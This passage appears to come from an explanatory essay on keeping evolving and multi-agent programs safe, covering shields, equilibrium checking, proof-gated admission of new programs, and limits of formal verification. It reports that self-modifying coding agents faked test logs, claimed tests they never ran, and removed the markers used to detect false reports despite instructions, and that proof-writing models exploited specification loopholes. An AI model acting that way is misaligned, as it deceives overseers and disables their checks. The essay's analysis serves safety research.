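With several agents, the main difficulty is size. A shield for ten agents with four actions each has to consider about a million combinations of actions in every state, so researchers try to build large shields out of small ones. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does this for agents that see only part of their surroundings, and reports handling much larger problems than earlier methods could while keeping the formal guarantee. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), each agent has its own shield. With the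 better of two shields, the agents reached many of their targets and never collided.

Separate shields can also rely on contracts, which are promises about what the other agents will do, as in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On the server, one program could promise to yield at a moderate load so that the other, which has urgent work, may push. The load then stays moderate, but if the first program breaks its promise, the load becomes high and the other can no longer be sure of preventing a crash. A contract is therefore safer between agents that one designer controls than between competitors, unless something enforces it.

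### Checking the equilibria instead

A shield guards against every move a rival could make, including moves that would hurt the rival itself. Rational verification excludes such moves and checks whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium of a game, or in all of them.

The answers can differ, as in the game with R′, where some equilibria never harm the bystander and others do. A designer who can't choose which equilibrium the population reaches needs the property to hold in all of them.

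Brice studies how to check a finished program by treating it as a player with a fixed strategy and asking whether its payoff is always above some threshold when the other players respond rationally. In games where payoffs are averages over an endless run, this problem is coNP-complete. If the program fails, there is a short counterexample that a computer can check quickly, but nobody knows a fast method that works for every game. The same is true of parity games, which can express goals in temporal logic. In energy games, where players must keep a reserve from running out, no algorithm can settle every case. For Nash equilibria, a search will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but it may run for ever if there isn't.

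Even checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium can be hard. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) proves that this problem is EXPTIME-complete in games with chance moves and a limited number of rounds, so any method of checking needs exponential time in the worst case.

A program can also pass a check because the game has no equilibrium, a problem that Brice calls the "temptation of chaos". It arises with subgame-perfect equilibria, in which the players' strategies must remain an equilibrium after every possible sequence of moves. In one example, a program that always receives 0 passes a check that its payoff is above 1, because there is no equilibrium in which it fails. To fix this, Brice considers the responses that come closest to being rational, so the program passes only if the threshold is below 0.

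Rational verification still depends on the selection link because, unlike a shield, it assumes that the players reach an equilibrium. KataGo was far from equilibrium, and its opponents won with moves that an analysis of perfect play might never have considered.

### Admitting only proven offspring

A designer can also check each new program once, when the variation operator produces it, instead of checking every action. Suppose every program in the first population has a property P, such as never playing F, and a gatekeeper admits a new program only if it comes with a proof of P. Selection then makes exact copies of some programs and deletes others, and neither step can introduce a program without P. By induction, every program in every later generation has P.

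This argument doesn't depend on the objective, the strength of competition or the way variants arise, so a language model that rewrites whole programs is as safe a source of variants as random mutation. Rice's theorem isn't an obstacle, because the gatekeeper doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any program without a valid proof, though it will also reject many harmless ones.

Tests don't support the same induction, because their errors accumulate. Suppose a test wrongly admits one in every 10,000 harmful variants. After it has examined 50,000 of them, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one has passed. If the harmful behaviour is as advantageous as F, one may be enough, because its descendants can take over.

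Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, first described in 2003, is a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that switching to the new code now has a higher expected score than continuing to search for something better. It starts with axioms about its hardware, environment and objective, and derives its proofs from them.

That proof is about the score, so it doesn't limit behaviour that the score rewards. In the four-move game, a Gödel machine that could prove that playing F raises its score would rewrite itself to play F. To prevent this, the designer would have to require a further proof that the new code never plays F and applies the same requirement to its own successors. Otherwise the next version could keep the ban but drop the requirement, which would let later versions play F. A gatekeeper outside the program that the program can't alter avoids this problem.

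It is very hard to prove that a change to a large program will be worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proofs with tests. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks. It keeps the versions that still work in an archive, and later versions can be built from any of them. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of software repair, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

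The researchers also found agents claiming to have run tests that they hadn't, and faking logs to show the tests passing. When the researchers made reducing these false reports the goal, some versions scored well by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect the reports, despite instructions not to. The archive recorded each version's ancestry, so the researchers could trace the change, but only after it had occurred. A gatekeeper that required a proof that the markers stayed in place would have rejected the change.

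### Language models that write the proofs

Proofs are becoming much easier to get. In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) had language models design search algorithms and prove limits on their running time in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each run started from random search, and the model had to produce a new algorithm with a better proven bound. The system never tested the algorithms against one another.

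The bound requires a potential between 0 and 1 that measures how far the algorithm is from a solution, and a proof that each step reduces the potential by at least ε with probability at least p and that increases are rare enough. The expected number of steps is then at most 4/(εp). For example, if each step has a 1 per cent chance of reducing the potential by 0.01, the bound is 40,000 steps.

Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 ended with a machine-checked bound. One problem, which Lehre invented so that the models couldn't have seen it before, is to find the largest set of points on a hidden ring with no two next to each other. A standard evolutionary algorithm takes exponential time to solve it. The model's algorithm finds neighbouring points by testing pairs, colours the points alternately around the ring, and chooses all the points of one colour. Its expected time grows only as n², where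 n is the number of bits in a candidate solution.

One run continued for five generations, and each successor came with a proof of a smaller upper bound on its expected running time than its predecessor's. For n = 100, the bound fell by a factor of about 300. This is a working example of admitting successors by proof, although the proofs were about speed rather than conduct. A smaller bound also doesn't show that the algorithm is faster, because a bound can be far above the true time. In another run, the model proved a bound of order n³ for an algorithm whose true expected time is of order n log n.

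The models also found loopholes. In an early version, they could satisfy a rule against random search by adding states that the algorithm would never reach. In two of the 12 completed runs, the algorithm learned the whole problem through a modest number of queries and then solved it with unlimited computation between queries, which the definition of running time didn't count. Another run improved on random search only by a constant factor, which left nine with a real polynomial bound. Every proof was correct, but the formal statement left out something that Lehre wanted.

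Strong models depended on the design of the system. On the ring problem, one that had to produce an algorithm and a proof in a single stage returned random search with a slightly better bound. Models with public weights completed none of 14 recent runs on a much easier problem.

Researchers also use language models to write proofs about ordinary software. Lehre describes systems that try to prove that an existing program meets a formal specification, and others that must produce both the program and its proof from the specification alone.

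Such proofs cover precise but limited claims. For example, one might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. If F exploited a memory error in the opponent's program, a proof of this kind could rule it out, but it wouldn't rule out G, the move that crashes the opponent by filling up its memory.

### Does the proof describe the world?

A gatekeeper can check only properties that someone has stated formally, and many important ones, such as "never misleads a customer", do not yet have an agreed formal definition. A designer could require a proof that every number in a sales pitch also appears in the product description, which is close to what El and Zou's automated judge looked for in political speeches. But if misleading customers still increased sales, selection would favour pitches that misled without using numbers. Some properties that can be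 stated formally, such as limits on memory or file access, do block serious kinds of harm.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. It requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. In the server example, the table of loads is the world model, "the server never crashes" is the specification, and the backwards calculation is the verifier.

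Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of the physical world accurate enough to turn proofs into strong guarantees. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't answer this objection, because a proof assumes that its model is correct. For example, the shield on the server would fail if another process sometimes raised the load, because the table omits that possibility.

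Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact if it allows for everything that might happen, as robust shields do with probabilities. But this extra caution can make it impossible to build a shield. Suppose the designer allows for an unexplained rise of one level on any turn. A moderate load may then become high even if the agent yields, so a moderate load is unsafe. A low load can rise to moderate whatever the agent does, so it is unsafe too, and no safe state is left.

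The designer could also watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a simple backup when they appear. This works only if the backup can still reach a safe state at that point. If the monitor first detected a problem at a high load, the switch would come too late, because the rival could crash the server even if the agent yielded from then on. The designer would have to set the monitor to trigger at a lower load and accept more false alarms.

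### Safe programs in an unsafe population

Proving that each program is safe doesn't necessarily prove that all of them are safe together. Suppose a gatekeeper proves that each program sends at most 100 requests a second to a server that can handle 5,000. Fifty programs can't overload the server. If selection raises their number to 60, they can send 6,000 requests a second and crash it, even though each program stays within its proven limit.

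The designer can fix this by having the gatekeeper keep a running total of the proven limits and admit a program, or an extra copy of one, only if the total would stay at or below 5,000. The same induction then shows that this total, which is a property of the whole population, never exceeds the server's capacity.

Some properties of a population depend on how its programs interact. In the pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues, two copies of the learning algorithm UCB kept prices near the maximum. A proof that neither copy ever sends the other a message would be correct, but customers would still pay the high price. To rule out such prices by checking programs, the gatekeeper would need proofs about how the programs behave together. A population of 1,000 different programs contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and every newcomer adds more. If the marketplace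 rejects any price above a cap, the designer doesn't need to check these combinations, because the cap holds whichever programs are trading.
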